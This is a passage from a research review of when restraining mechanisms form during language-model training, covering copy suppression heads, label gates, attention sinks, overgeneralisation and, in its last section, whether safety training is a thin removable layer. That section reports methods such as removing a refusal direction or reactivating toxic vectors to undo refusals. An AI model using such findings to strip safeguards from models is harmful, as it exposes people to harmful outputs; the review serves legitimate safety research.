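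A second control moved the head's output instead of its weights. Inserting L8H9's output from the finished 160M model into the early one raised the logit difference by 0.58, while inserting the output of another head of similar size raised it by 0.01. Some of the remaining gap comes from heads that promote Mary. In the 410M model, adding the finished weights of the eight strongest such heads raised the share of the full gap closed from 68% to 88%.

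The transplant also shows that the early network already supplied much of the input the suppressor needs. The network lacked a head that used this input well. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of this work, reports that during the dip a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy, from the state at the second name, whether that name was a repeat. The accuracy was about 89% even in an untrained network, so much of this signal was available before any learning.

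*Talking Heads*, an independent study of the same model by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), suggests something similar. They found a head in the fully trained Pythia 160M that steers a name mover's attention away from one of the names. Adding the part of that head's weights that carries the signal to earlier checkpoints strengthened the inhibition there, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition.

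None of these experiments shows that suppression could develop only after copying. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head only into checkpoints where copying was already harmful. Transplanting it into a checkpoint from before copying became harmful could show whether the head is useful when there are no copying errors to correct.

It is also unclear whether L8H9 responds to copying at all, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small. Nine of the 21 copying heads in the 160M model are in layer 8 or above, so L8H9 cannot read their output. It could read the other twelve, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test the effect of cutting that connection. They found that the fully trained head relies partly on information about repetition from early in the network. When they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output for a sentence without a repeated name, L8H9's attention to the second "John"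 fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this influence reached the head directly, so other parts of the network must have passed it on, possibly including the copying heads.

### What recurs in other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the same pattern in more models and in three other tasks, but they did not run every experiment in every setting. The table shows each part of the account separately.

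| Setting | Early preference for the wrong answer | Copying heads shown to cause it | Later suppressor inactive at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other Pythia models, 70M to 12B | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two GPT-2 models | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| OLMo 1B | Yes, slight | Not tested | Not tested |
| Greater-Than | At 160M and 1B, not at 410M | Not tested | Not tested |
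| Factual recall | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Subject–verb agreement | Not found | Not tested | Not tested |

The GPT-2 result is the closest match. Dahiya and Blondin used two models that a Stanford group had trained independently. At step 1,500, both models preferred the repeated name. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output with its output for a sentence without repetition improved the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Averaging out the head that later became the suppressor changed it by only about 0.002. By the end of training, averaging out the suppressors lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51. The suppressor was a different head in each model but became important late in both. However, replacing a whole feed-forward block's output does not show that copying heads caused the early errors.

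There is less evidence for OLMo. At an early checkpoint the model chose correctly in 43.7% of sentences, and replacing the state at the second "John" raised the logit difference by just 0.045. At the end of training the same replacement lowered it by 5.14. The effect clearly changed direction, but no one traced the heads responsible, and they may work differently from Pythia's. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared finished models from the two families on this test. Ablating the heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised a 1B OLMo model's accuracy by 6.

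In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 23. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal state at "23" with the state from a sentence with a different starting year. This raised the score of all three Pythia models at step 1,000 but lowered it at the end of training. So the information at "23" first hurt the models' predictions and later helped them, as with the second "John". Dahiya and Blondin did not look for a copier or a suppressor. The 410M model was already right slightly more than half the time at step 1,000, so the reversal can happen without a drop below chance.

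Factual recall offers better evidence about suppression. The model reads one fact, then a second, and must complete the first fact again without giving the answer to the second. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000, then recovered to 92%. An attention head that strongly suppressed the competing answer in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. Subject–verb agreement did not follow this pattern. When a distracting noun stood between the subject and the verb, replacing the model's internal state at that noun helped slightly throughout training.

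### Could an earlier suppressor have escaped notice?

Dahiya and Blondin picked the suppressors from finished models, so they could have missed one that worked early in training and then changed roles. This is a realistic worry because Tigges and colleagues found heads in this same model that gained and lost roles.

One head in the 160M model may have changed roles in this way, but in the opposite direction. Head 6 of layer 6 is among the 21 that Dahiya and Blondin identified as harmful at the low point, and it is also the inhibition head that Merullo and colleagues found in the finished model. If both descriptions are right, this head first helped the model copy John and later helped keep it from doing so, much as one head of the list-sorting network turned from copying to suppression. Dahiya and Blondin warn that individual heads in their set may have had different roles, so this one may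 never have been a copying head. Either way, L8H9 does not account for all the restraint in the model.

In one of several relevant appendix experiments, Dahiya and Blondin widened the search from one suppressor to 14 in the original 160M model and 15 in the separately trained one. They then measured copying and suppression with the same intervention. In the separately trained model, the copying heads first became reliably harmful at step 1,800, and the suppressing set first became reliably helpful at step 6,000. This makes it less likely that the order comes from following a single unrepresentative head. But they chose the larger set from the finished model too, so it could miss the same kind of early suppressor.

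The separately trained model's accuracy began to recover after step 2,850, more than 3,000 steps before the suppressing set reliably helped. Something else may have stopped the decline, or the set may have begun to help before the test could detect it. In the original 160M model, the copying heads eventually became useful, so a change in copying could explain part of the recovery.

Another experiment tested whether the copying heads themselves restrain copying. When a name occurs twice, a copying head divides its attention between the two mentions. If the head had learned to limit the copying of John, its own split should have done less harm than an even one. Dahiya and Blondin measured seven cases. The difference was below 0.02 in all of them, and in six the head's own split did more harm. Substantial restraint of this kind is therefore unlikely, but the experiment did not test for suppression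 by other heads.

There is slight evidence that the early model may already have restrained copying weakly. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the early model's internal state that distinguishes repeated names from new ones, and they subtracted it at the second "John". If the model had been using this signal to favour John, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions made almost no difference. They conclude that this signal was not the source of the harm. But the result is also consistent with some part of the early model already using the signal against John, too weakly to overcome the copying. The effect is small, and the experiment was not designed to find such a part.

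It would not be hard to check directly whether any suppression was present before or during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin already replaced every head at the low point when they searched for copying heads, but the paper reports only the heads whose replacement helped. Heads whose replacement made the model favour John more would be candidates for early suppressors, and the check would look for them at the low point and at earlier checkpoints. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that strong suppression came after harmful copying, but weaker suppression may have started earlier.

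### Why copying came first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open two explanations of the order. It could follow from the learning argument, or the training data could have set it, for instance if simple copying is useful far more often than the exception to it.

They trained several small models from scratch to explore the role of the data. In one experiment, sentences like the one about Mary and John made up 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the training sequences, and the rest was text from Wikipedia. They tested each model on names it had not seen in those sentences. Without the added sentences, the model never learned to choose the right name. At 5% and 15%, accuracy dipped just below 50% and then rose to about 90%, and the dip appeared with all three random seeds. At 30%, the models were already above 50% at the first test after training began.

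The visible dip therefore depends on how often simple copying gives the wrong answer in the training data. This does not show which of the two explanations is right, because more frequent exceptions would also strengthen the training pressure to suppress copying as soon as it appeared, which could make the gap too short to see. Dahiya and Blondin measured only accuracy in these models, so it is not known whether copying heads still formed before suppressing heads at 30%.

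An even simpler task used no language. The model saw three symbols and usually had to repeat the last one. When the last symbol matched the first, it had to give the middle one instead. These exceptions made up between 2% and 10% of the examples. All ten models did worse than chance on the exceptions for a period during training. A common rule with a rare exception is enough to produce a dip, and the result fits the idea that networks learn common patterns first. We can learn little about attention heads from it, because copying here meant only following the common rule.

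Copying can apparently do harm for a long time without the model learning to restrain it effectively before training ends. Dahiya and Blondin trained two further models on ordinary web text, one for 200,000 steps and the other for 105,000. Both preferred the repeated name on average for long stretches, with logit differences as low as −0.26. Neither later developed a strong preference for the right name, and one still preferred the repeated name on average when its training ended.

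Dahiya and Blondin propose changing how copying develops and then measuring suppression, which could distinguish between the explanations. If suppression depends on copying, delaying copying should also delay suppression, but if the data determine the timing of each independently, suppression should appear at about its usual time. The experiment would need frequent checkpoints and a new search for suppressing heads at each one, since a change in training could easily result in a different head doing the suppressing.

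*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes Hapax, a training method that weakens one kind of copying by excluding tokens that belong to a repeated sequence from the loss. Training therefore does not reward the model for predicting those tokens by copying, and its performance on a verbatim repetition task dropped by 66%. A researcher could look for suppressing heads in checkpoints of a model trained this way.

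However, Hapax would not be a reliable test for names. It leaves out only repeated sequences of two or more tokens, so a model could still learn to copy a single name. It also removes many cases where copying would be right but keeps those where it would be wrong, which could teach the model to avoid repetition for reasons unrelated to any copying it had already learned. A more targeted experiment would hold the copying heads' outputs at their averages for part of training and then let them vary again, while checking that other heads had not taken over the copying.

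Researchers could also try to make copying develop earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads form earlier by changing how a model builds its keys. If suppression also developed earlier in such a model, that would favour the learning argument, unless unrelated abilities had all developed earlier too.

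## The case that there is no fixed order

In Pythia, strong suppression of copying came after copying had begun to cause errors. That order may reflect Pythia and its training data more than restraint in general. Training builds whatever lowers the loss most at the time, and a restraint lowers the loss only if the unrestrained behaviour causes errors. How much it lowers the loss depends on how common those errors are and whether the network can avoid them another way. These conditions differ between datasets and models, so a restraint might appear together with the behaviour, hundreds of billions of tokens later, or never.

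This view can accept the learning argument's point that a suppressor that responds to copying has nothing to suppress until some copying exists. But that only rules out restraint coming first, for this one kind of restraint, and it doesn't determine how long after the behaviour the restraint appears. If that gap can be close to zero in one model and very long in another, knowing that restraint comes second is little help in predicting what a model will do at a given checkpoint.

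### Copying and suppression in the same few billion tokens

Tigges and colleagues scored name movers and copy suppression heads at each checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, at similar points in models of different sizes. Copy suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, but how fast they emerged and how strong they became varied from model to model. On its own, this result suggests that the two mechanisms form together.

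The window that Tigges and colleagues report, between 2 and 8 billion tokens, is also consistent with a short lag. Pythia's checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart at this stage, so only three fall inside the window, and a lag of one or even two checkpoints would fit. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy was lowest at the second of these checkpoints, and L8H9 was attending strongly to the repeated name by the third.

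Their scores were also not designed to order two events this close together. The name-mover score comes from a head's weights and measures whether the head would raise a name's logit if it attended only to that name. A head can therefore get a high score before it has learned which name to attend to. The copy suppression score comes from running the model on ordinary text, so it also depends on where the head attends. Tigges and colleagues also scored only the heads that belonged to the task's circuit at each checkpoint, and they warn that these circuits mean little while the model performs badly, as Pythia does during the period when it prefers the wrong name.

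Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. All Pythia models train on the same text, which would explain why models of different sizes learn the same things at about the same time. Larger models did not always learn faster. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the Mary and John task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. If Tigges and colleagues are right, finding the same order in several sizes of Pythia is weaker evidence for a fixed order than it seems, because the shared data could have produced that order each time.

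### A gap that differs between two sizes of one model

A much longer gap appears in a different kind of copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts that list short sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar". Complaints might have one label and compliments the other. The model then has to label one more sentence. It cannot have learned what the labels stand for in pretraining, so it has to copy the right one from the prompt.

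In Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, roughly 90 attention heads do this copying. These heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to labels whose sentences belong to the same class as the new one. Another mechanism, the gate, lets them do this once some label has occurred twice, through a signal that comes partly from heads that detect repeated tokens. If every label is different, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy very little. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

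The first token matters because a head that is not copying still has to put its fixed amount of attention somewhere. Gao and Gao write the share of attention that goes to matching labels as

m = n·e^L ÷ (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n is the number that match the class of the new sentence. L is the attention score of a matching label and S is that of the first token, both measured relative to a label that does not match. r covers all other tokens. For example, suppose two of four labels match, with L = 2 and r = 2. The matching labels get 20% of the attention if S is 4, and 69% if the gate lowers S to 1. In three readers that Gao and Gao measured, adding the gate signal lowered the first token's score relative to a matching label by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65.

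To find out when the parts appear, they tested checkpoints of two sizes of OLMo-2, a successor to OLMo. Each test used 30 prompts in which two labels each occurred twice and 30 in which four labels each occurred once.

| Model | Copies a repeated label | Mostly withholds a label when none repeats | Picks labels by class when none repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | By 21 billion tokens | Between 315 and 839 billion | Never |
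| OLMo-2 7B | By 42 billion tokens | By 42 billion | By 630 billion |

*The earliest checkpoints tested were at 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B model.*

The 1B model still gave a label on 60 to 73% of the prompts that had no repeated label at its first three checkpoints, but on only 3 to 17% at its last three. Each figure is rough because it comes from 30 prompts, but sampling noise would not produce a drop this large.

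Gao and Gao conclude that the mechanism assembles in a fixed order, with copying first, withholding second and matching by class last. They argue that each part depends on the one before it, since a model cannot withhold copying until it can copy. That could explain why withholding did not come first, but not why the 1B model went on copying for at least another 294 billion tokens before it learned to withhold. In the 7B model any gap was at most 42 billion tokens, and there may have been none, because copying and withholding were both present at the first checkpoint.

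Withholding doesn't have to come before matching by class, either. Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch, and several learned to match by class without ever developing a gate.

In the 7B model, withholding came before matching by class, which reverses the usual order. At 42 billion tokens, the model already withheld labels on most prompts without a repeat, but it could not yet pick the right label on such prompts. In Gao and Gao's account, matching by class is one of the abilities that withholding holds back. Presumably the restraint could form because a simpler kind of copying already existed. Whether a restraint came first or second can therefore depend on which behaviour we compare it with.

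These dates come from the models' answers, so the late restraint in OLMo-2 may not be the gate that Gao and Gao found in Qwen. The heads that detect repeated tokens give some reason to doubt that the two are the same. These heads help to open the gate in Qwen, but ablating such heads in the fully trained OLMo-2 1B raised the share of no-repeat prompts that received a label from 17% to 73%, so there they were helping to hold labels back.

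### A restraint that forms only when copying is sometimes wrong

The small transformers provide the best evidence that training data can determine whether a restraint forms at all. Each had four layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters. Gao and Gao trained them on an artificial version of the labelling task, in which a "sentence" was three words that shared exactly one hidden class. Each prompt had two to six labelled sentences followed by one to label. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the model could not memorise them.

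Gao and Gao used three versions of the training prompts and trained three models on each. In one version, half the prompts had a repeated label and half did not, but the right answer always followed from the examples. In another, every prompt had a repeated label. The six models trained on these two versions all learned the task and answered equally well with and without a repeat, preferring the right label by 8.8 to 10.7 nats. None had a gate. A direction fitted to separate prompts with a repeat from those without did no better than chance on new prompts, and moving the model's internal state along it had no consistent effect.

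In the third version, the answer to a prompt without a repeated label was an unpredictable label that had not appeared in the examples, so copying was always wrong on those prompts. Four of five models learned the task. One of them trained for 40,000 steps, as in the other versions, and the other three for 80,000. All four preferred the right label much more strongly when a label repeated, by 8.7 to 9.1 nats, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 when none did. The fitted direction now separated new prompts with 81 to 100% accuracy.

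Gao and Gao then checked whether the models used this direction. In two models, moving the state of a prompt with a repeat towards "no repeat" cut the preference from about 9 nats to 0.7 and 1.1, while a random change of the same size left it at 7.0 and 5.8. Moving the state the other way raised the preference from 2.3 to 8.0 nats in one model and from 2.0 to 4.0 in another. Three of the four models showed a large effect in at least one of the two tests, and the evidence for a working gate is weaker in the fourth.

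This result is consistent with the learning argument. In the arithmetic given earlier, training strengthens a suppressor only where copying makes a word too likely. When copying is always right, that error never occurs and no restraint forms. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a behaviour will acquire a restraint simply because it has existed long enough.

The order remains an open question because Gao and Gao did not measure when the gate formed during these runs. On the first two versions of the prompts, the models learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps. Saving frequent checkpoints while a model learns the third version would show whether it first copies on every prompt and then learns to hold back, or learns both at once. This would take little compute, since the model has only 3.4 million parameters. Researchers could also test whether any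 delay between learning to copy and learning to hold back shrinks when copying is wrong more often.

### Whether an attention sink is a restraint

Qwen's reader heads place their unused attention on the first token, which makes it an attention sink. Xu measured when sinks spread in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, by counting the heads that attend overwhelmingly to the first token on a copying test. If sinks are a form of restraint, they often develop late.

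| Model | At least three induction heads | 10% of heads use the sink | 50% of heads use the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

*Each entry is the first checkpoint tested at which the model had reached the level.*

The models also differ in how abruptly the share of heads using the sink rises. In OLMo 1B, it jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint that Xu tested. It rose gradually in Pythia, from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at the end, and in OLMoE, where it reached 76%.

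The length of the gap depends on how it is measured. By the 50% mark, sinks come 11 to 50 times later than induction heads in all three models. By the 10% mark, Pythia shows no gap, but Xu's previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion tokens, so a gap could have occurred between checkpoints. In OLMo, Xu dates both the first sink and the first induction heads to about 10 billion tokens, but hardly any other heads used the sink until after 52 billion. Xu attributes the differences between models to their data and architecture, but each model was trained with only one random seed, so chance may also have contributed.

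Whether this bears on restraint depends on why a head attends to the sink. A head may attend there because it has nothing to do on that input, in which case no behaviour is being restrained. Xu's count cannot distinguish such heads from ones that would otherwise copy. All three Pythia heads that had become useless for copying by the end of training had switched to the sink, as had one such head in OLMoE.

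Gao and Gao's experiments separate the two possibilities better because they changed what controls the attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, they ablated 16 heads that score highly on a standard test for induction heads. The readers in the middle layers then moved their attention from the sink to the labels, and the model's preference for the right label rose by about 1 nat. The 16 heads were therefore a restraining mechanism that had kept the readers from acting, and the sink was only where the readers' attention went.

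The readers still pick up something from the sink that affects the answer, though its usual effect is small. In Qwen, removing what the readers take from the first token lowered the preference for the right label by about 0.3 nats when no label repeated, and by almost nothing when one did. Replacing it with the first token's content from another prompt lowered the preference by 1.5 nats.

If a restraint works by sending attention to the sink, it may not be able to develop until heads can use the sink. It would then appear late for a reason unrelated to correcting errors. The timing is at least compatible with this, since sinks spread through OLMo 1B between 117 and 264 billion tokens and OLMo-2 1B began to withhold labels later, between 315 and 839 billion. But these are different models, and nobody has measured both changes in the same one.

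### The same function in different heads

Even where one function clearly forms before another, the heads that carry them out in the finished model may have formed in a different order. The early and final sets of induction heads in Xu's three models overlap by only about a third. In OLMo, this is because new heads joined the set and none left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern. Early in training, both attended to the token to be copied more than 150 times as much as to an average position. By the end, one attended to it 3 times as much and the other about as much as to an average position.

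Some heads that carry out a behaviour can form after the heads that restrain it. One of the three main induction heads in the finished Pythia 1B showed no sign of that role at 6 billion tokens of training but had acquired it by 80 billion. If copy suppression in that model emerged on the timescale that Tigges and colleagues describe, this copying head formed after the restraint on copying. Comparing only these two parts of the finished model would suggest that restraint came first.

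Heads also change roles in tasks that involve no restraint. Tigges and colleagues tracked successor heads, which raise the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Towards the end of training, the main successor head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia lost this role and a head in the last layer performed it more strongly, while the model's performance stayed level.

The functions were steadier than the heads that performed them. Once the circuit for the Mary and John test had formed, name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect of all heads on the choice of name, at every checkpoint that Tigges and colleagues examined. So it makes sense to ask when suppression began, provided researchers search for the heads again at each checkpoint. Sinks are an exception to this movement among heads, because in Xu's models a head that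 had begun to use the sink kept using it.

### Learning not to overgeneralise

Children seem to learn some language behaviours before they learn to restrain them. A child who has heard both "the ball rolled" and "she rolled the ball" may say "Mom laughed the baby", and stop only later. Psycholinguists call the error "overgeneralisation" and the recovery from it "retreat". Adults rarely correct such sentences, so it is unclear what teaches children to stop.

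*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) studies small language models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and carers. By the end of training, the models assigned a lower probability to the ungrammatical "Mom laughed the baby" than to "Mom made the baby laugh". Wang, Shi and Misra tested the models every 50 steps but did not establish that the models overgeneralised first, or identify when they stopped, so the paper is not evidence for either order. They describe the tendency to avoid overgeneralising as volatile during training and leave its course to later work.

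Wang, Shi and Misra's main experiment does show that it can be hard to predict which data will produce a restraint. On one theory of child language, each "made the baby laugh" counts as evidence against "laughed the baby", because the speaker could have used the shorter form and did not. They trained models on data with the "made" sentences removed for one verb at a time, and comparison models on data with an equal number of that verb's other sentences removed. If the theory held for these models, removing the "made" sentences should have made the wrong form more probable, but for most of the six verbs it became less probable.

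A likely reason is that many other verbs allow both forms, as in "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". The models may have learned that the two forms go together, so that seeing one made the other more probable. When a training batch contained a "made" sentence, the models' losses on new sentences of both kinds tended to move in the same direction. Removing the roughly 7,500 "made" sentences for all verbs at once had the effect the theory predicts, but only weakly. Examples that ought to teach a restraint can apparently strengthen the behaviour instead, at least in models of this size.

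In *ZhoBLiMP* (2024), Liu, Shen and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Chinese text and tested them at 47 points in training on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. In at least four of 15 areas of grammar, accuracy fell during roughly the first 100 million tokens and then recovered. Other areas showed no such dip, so even within one training run, early error followed by correction is common but not universal.

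A dip of this kind need not involve restraint. Liu and colleagues studied the Chinese counterparts of "any man will do what?", which is unacceptable, and "that man will do what?", which is fine. Early in training, a model preferred "any man" to "that man" as a phrase. Later it took account of the whole sentence, and its accuracy rose. Some part of the network may have learned to hold the early preference back, or the preference may have been overwritten as the model learned more about sentences. We can't determine which from accuracy alone. The dip in Pythia's accuracy on names is better evidence of restraint because Dahiya and Blondin also traced the attention heads behind it.

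### Restraints that nobody has dated

Most evidence on timing concerns a few mechanisms that are easy to recognise at every checkpoint. Other mechanisms are known mainly from finished models. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen3-4B, which they call brakes, that lower the logit of whichever label came last. Without these heads, the model's preference for the right label almost tripled, but the model also became biased towards the most recent label. The brakes therefore correct a bias but reduce the model's confidence, much as copy suppression does in GPT-2 Small.

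No one knows when the brakes form or what training pressure produces them. Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many examples, where a bias towards the last label reduces accuracy, to strengthen them. They trained one copy of the model on such prompts and another on prompts with few examples, for 400 steps each. Ablating the brakes afterwards raised the preference for the right label by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, about the same as the 1.39 in the original model. The readers changed instead, and ablating them did about three times as much damage in both copies as in the original.

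The training pressure that seemed most likely to strengthen this restraint did not do so, which fits poorly with the view that a restraint simply follows the pressure. Four hundred steps may be too few, or training may have changed the readers more easily than the brakes.

Another example is entropy neurons, which are units in the feed-forward blocks that mainly change how confident a model is, with little effect on which token it ranks first. Some of them appear to inhibit copying from the prompt. Tigges and colleagues, Xu, and Gao and Gao followed attention heads or the models' answers through training, so their results don't show when entropy neurons form, and possibly nobody has measured this. These neurons could be a useful test, since a neuron that lowers confidence in general might help a model before it has learned to copy.

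## The case that safety training adds a late and removable restraint

In pretraining, the data and the network determine when a restraint forms. In safety training, developers choose the time, and they mostly train refusal into models that have finished pretraining. One argument concludes that refusal is a thin layer over intact abilities, and that a model can lose the layer and keep the abilities. It has three premises:

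1. The model learns the dangerous abilities before safety training. This would be false if the base model lacked those abilities or already refused to use them.
2. Safety training leaves the abilities in place and adds a restraint. This would be false if the abilities stayed away once the restraint had gone, or if the model needed as much training to regain them as a model that never had them.
3. Later training can weaken the restraint while the abilities stay. This would be false if refusal survived later training, or weakened only when the abilities did.

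All three premises could be true even if a restraint learned early in pretraining were just as easy to remove, so they don't show that the restraint is removable because it is late.

### Abilities before refusal

Base models comply with most harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, open models from Meta and Google. The base version of Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the assistant version 0%. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. These figures don't show whether the answers would work.

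Some refusal is present before safety training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B opened with a refusal phrase on 21% of harmful requests. Two assistants built on it did so on 99% and 98%.

The first premise is weaker for abilities that models gain during post-training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) followed four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters through two stages of post-training. After the first stage, the models gave harmful answers to at most 16% of harmful requests. During the second stage, their average accuracy on 17 maths and reasoning tasks rose (from 51% to 62% in the largest model). If a dangerous ability depends on that gain, the model acquired the ability after it had learned to refuse harmful requests.

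### When refusal becomes functional

The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. Some developers then add reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to tasks a program can check, such as maths problems. The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model after each stage. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) used these checkpoints to find out when refusal becomes functional.

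Labunets looked for a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal states that separates harmful from harmless requests and influences whether the model refuses. Earlier researchers had found that a single such direction largely controls refusal in many assistants. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless ones. A direction could also separate the two kinds of request without affecting the answer, so the test of whether it influences refusal is whether removing it reduces refusals.

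On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and removing the direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals. Removing it after DPO and reinforcement learning reduced them much more.

Refusal came to depend more on this one direction over these stages, which could make refusal easier to remove from the later checkpoints. The refusal rate had little room to increase, because the model already refused nearly everything after SFT. The direction itself hardly changed after SFT.

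Labunets warns that the stages differ in objective, data and number of updates, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the change. The base model may also have another refusal mechanism that this method misses. Because there is only one checkpoint per stage, the comparison also can't show whether refusal formed suddenly or gradually during SFT.

Du and colleagues found a similar difference between base models and assistants. Post-training had barely changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but the refusal direction in the base Llama model had little in common with the one in either assistant. Removing the base model's direction from the assistants hardly reduced their refusals. However, adding it to one of them made that assistant refuse 85% of harmless requests, so that assistant's refusal may build partly on something from pretraining.

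### Whether later training preserves refusal

Bhalla and colleagues tested how DPO affects an existing refusal direction. They took the direction from each of their four models after SFT and used it to strengthen or weaken refusal in the same model after DPO. It worked about as well as a direction computed from the post-DPO model. Ordinary DPO had therefore preserved the representation, even though the models became less safe.

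| Model | Safety score | Accuracy | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849 → 0.758 | 0.404 → 0.434 | 0.888 → 0.988 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.874 → 0.830 | 0.541 → 0.629 | 0.896 → 0.980 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.904 → 0.815 | 0.588 → 0.698 | 0.900 → 1.000 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.911 → 0.775 | 0.507 → 0.623 | 0.884 → 0.976 |

*Each entry gives the value after SFT, then after DPO. The safety score is an average over five benchmarks, and higher is safer.*

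A model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse less if DPO raises the signal strength needed to trigger a refusal. The last column fits this explanation, since the models also became more likely to answer harmless requests.

Bhalla and colleagues traced the fall in safety to the preference data. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected answer refused. When they dropped the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance, the four safety scores were between 0.835 and 0.917. Three were higher than after SFT and the fourth was slightly lower. Accuracy stayed within 0.01 of ordinary DPO.

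This is direct but limited evidence for the third premise. Refusal weakened because the training favoured compliance, not simply because safety training had stopped. The filtered data may also have continued to teach refusal, so the experiment doesn't show what a long period of training on unrelated data would do. The accuracy tasks cover maths and reasoning rather than dangerous knowledge, so the rise in harmful answers from the largest model, from 7.4% to 19.7%, is better evidence that the relevant abilities remained.

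### Whether fine-tuning covers abilities or erases them

Much of the support for the second premise comes from experiments from 2023 and 2024. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial strings to control which abilities the models had. They trained one model to count the occurrences of "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" using strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a". A model could get these right by counting "a" and adding one. The fine-tuned model did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. This suggests that it had kept the old ability and added a small step on top, which Jain and colleagues called a wrapper.

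Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the original counting. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of "a"s from the model's internal states. Retraining restored the old ability too, in about 3,000 steps, a modest advantage over the 4,500 needed by a model that had started out counting "b". When pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

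A second experiment came closer to safety training, because its aim was to stop a behaviour. Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. They also pretrained a comparison model on stories without twists. A classifier found twists in 12% of the stories from each of two fine-tuned models and the comparison model. The researchers then trained all three on stories with twists.

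| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% |

*Share of stories with a twist.*

The fine-tuned models relearned counting faster, so fine-tuning had left some of that ability intact. However, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the higher of these rates sometimes damaged the original counting ability. The second premise may therefore depend on the learning rate used in safety training.

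Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the language model GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO against toxic language. Its feed-forward blocks contain vectors that promote insults and obscenities when active. DPO lowered the toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Small changes across many layers had shifted the model's internal states so that they activated the vectors less. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

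Later work showed that these vectors account for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) describes an experiment that set the toxic neurons in several models to their post-DPO activity and left the rest of the network unchanged. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction, depending on the model. The restraint is therefore spread across more of the network than Lee and colleagues thought. Because most of the change happened elsewhere, the unchanged vectors are also weaker evidence that the whole ability survived.

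Du and colleagues complicated the idea of a wrapper in a different way. They compared how base models and assistants process simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Post-training hardly changed where in the network the facts were stored. Internal states from the base model still worked when transplanted into the assistant, but transplants from the assistant into the base model often failed. Post-training thus did more than add a small step at the end, because it kept the old representations and also developed new ones.

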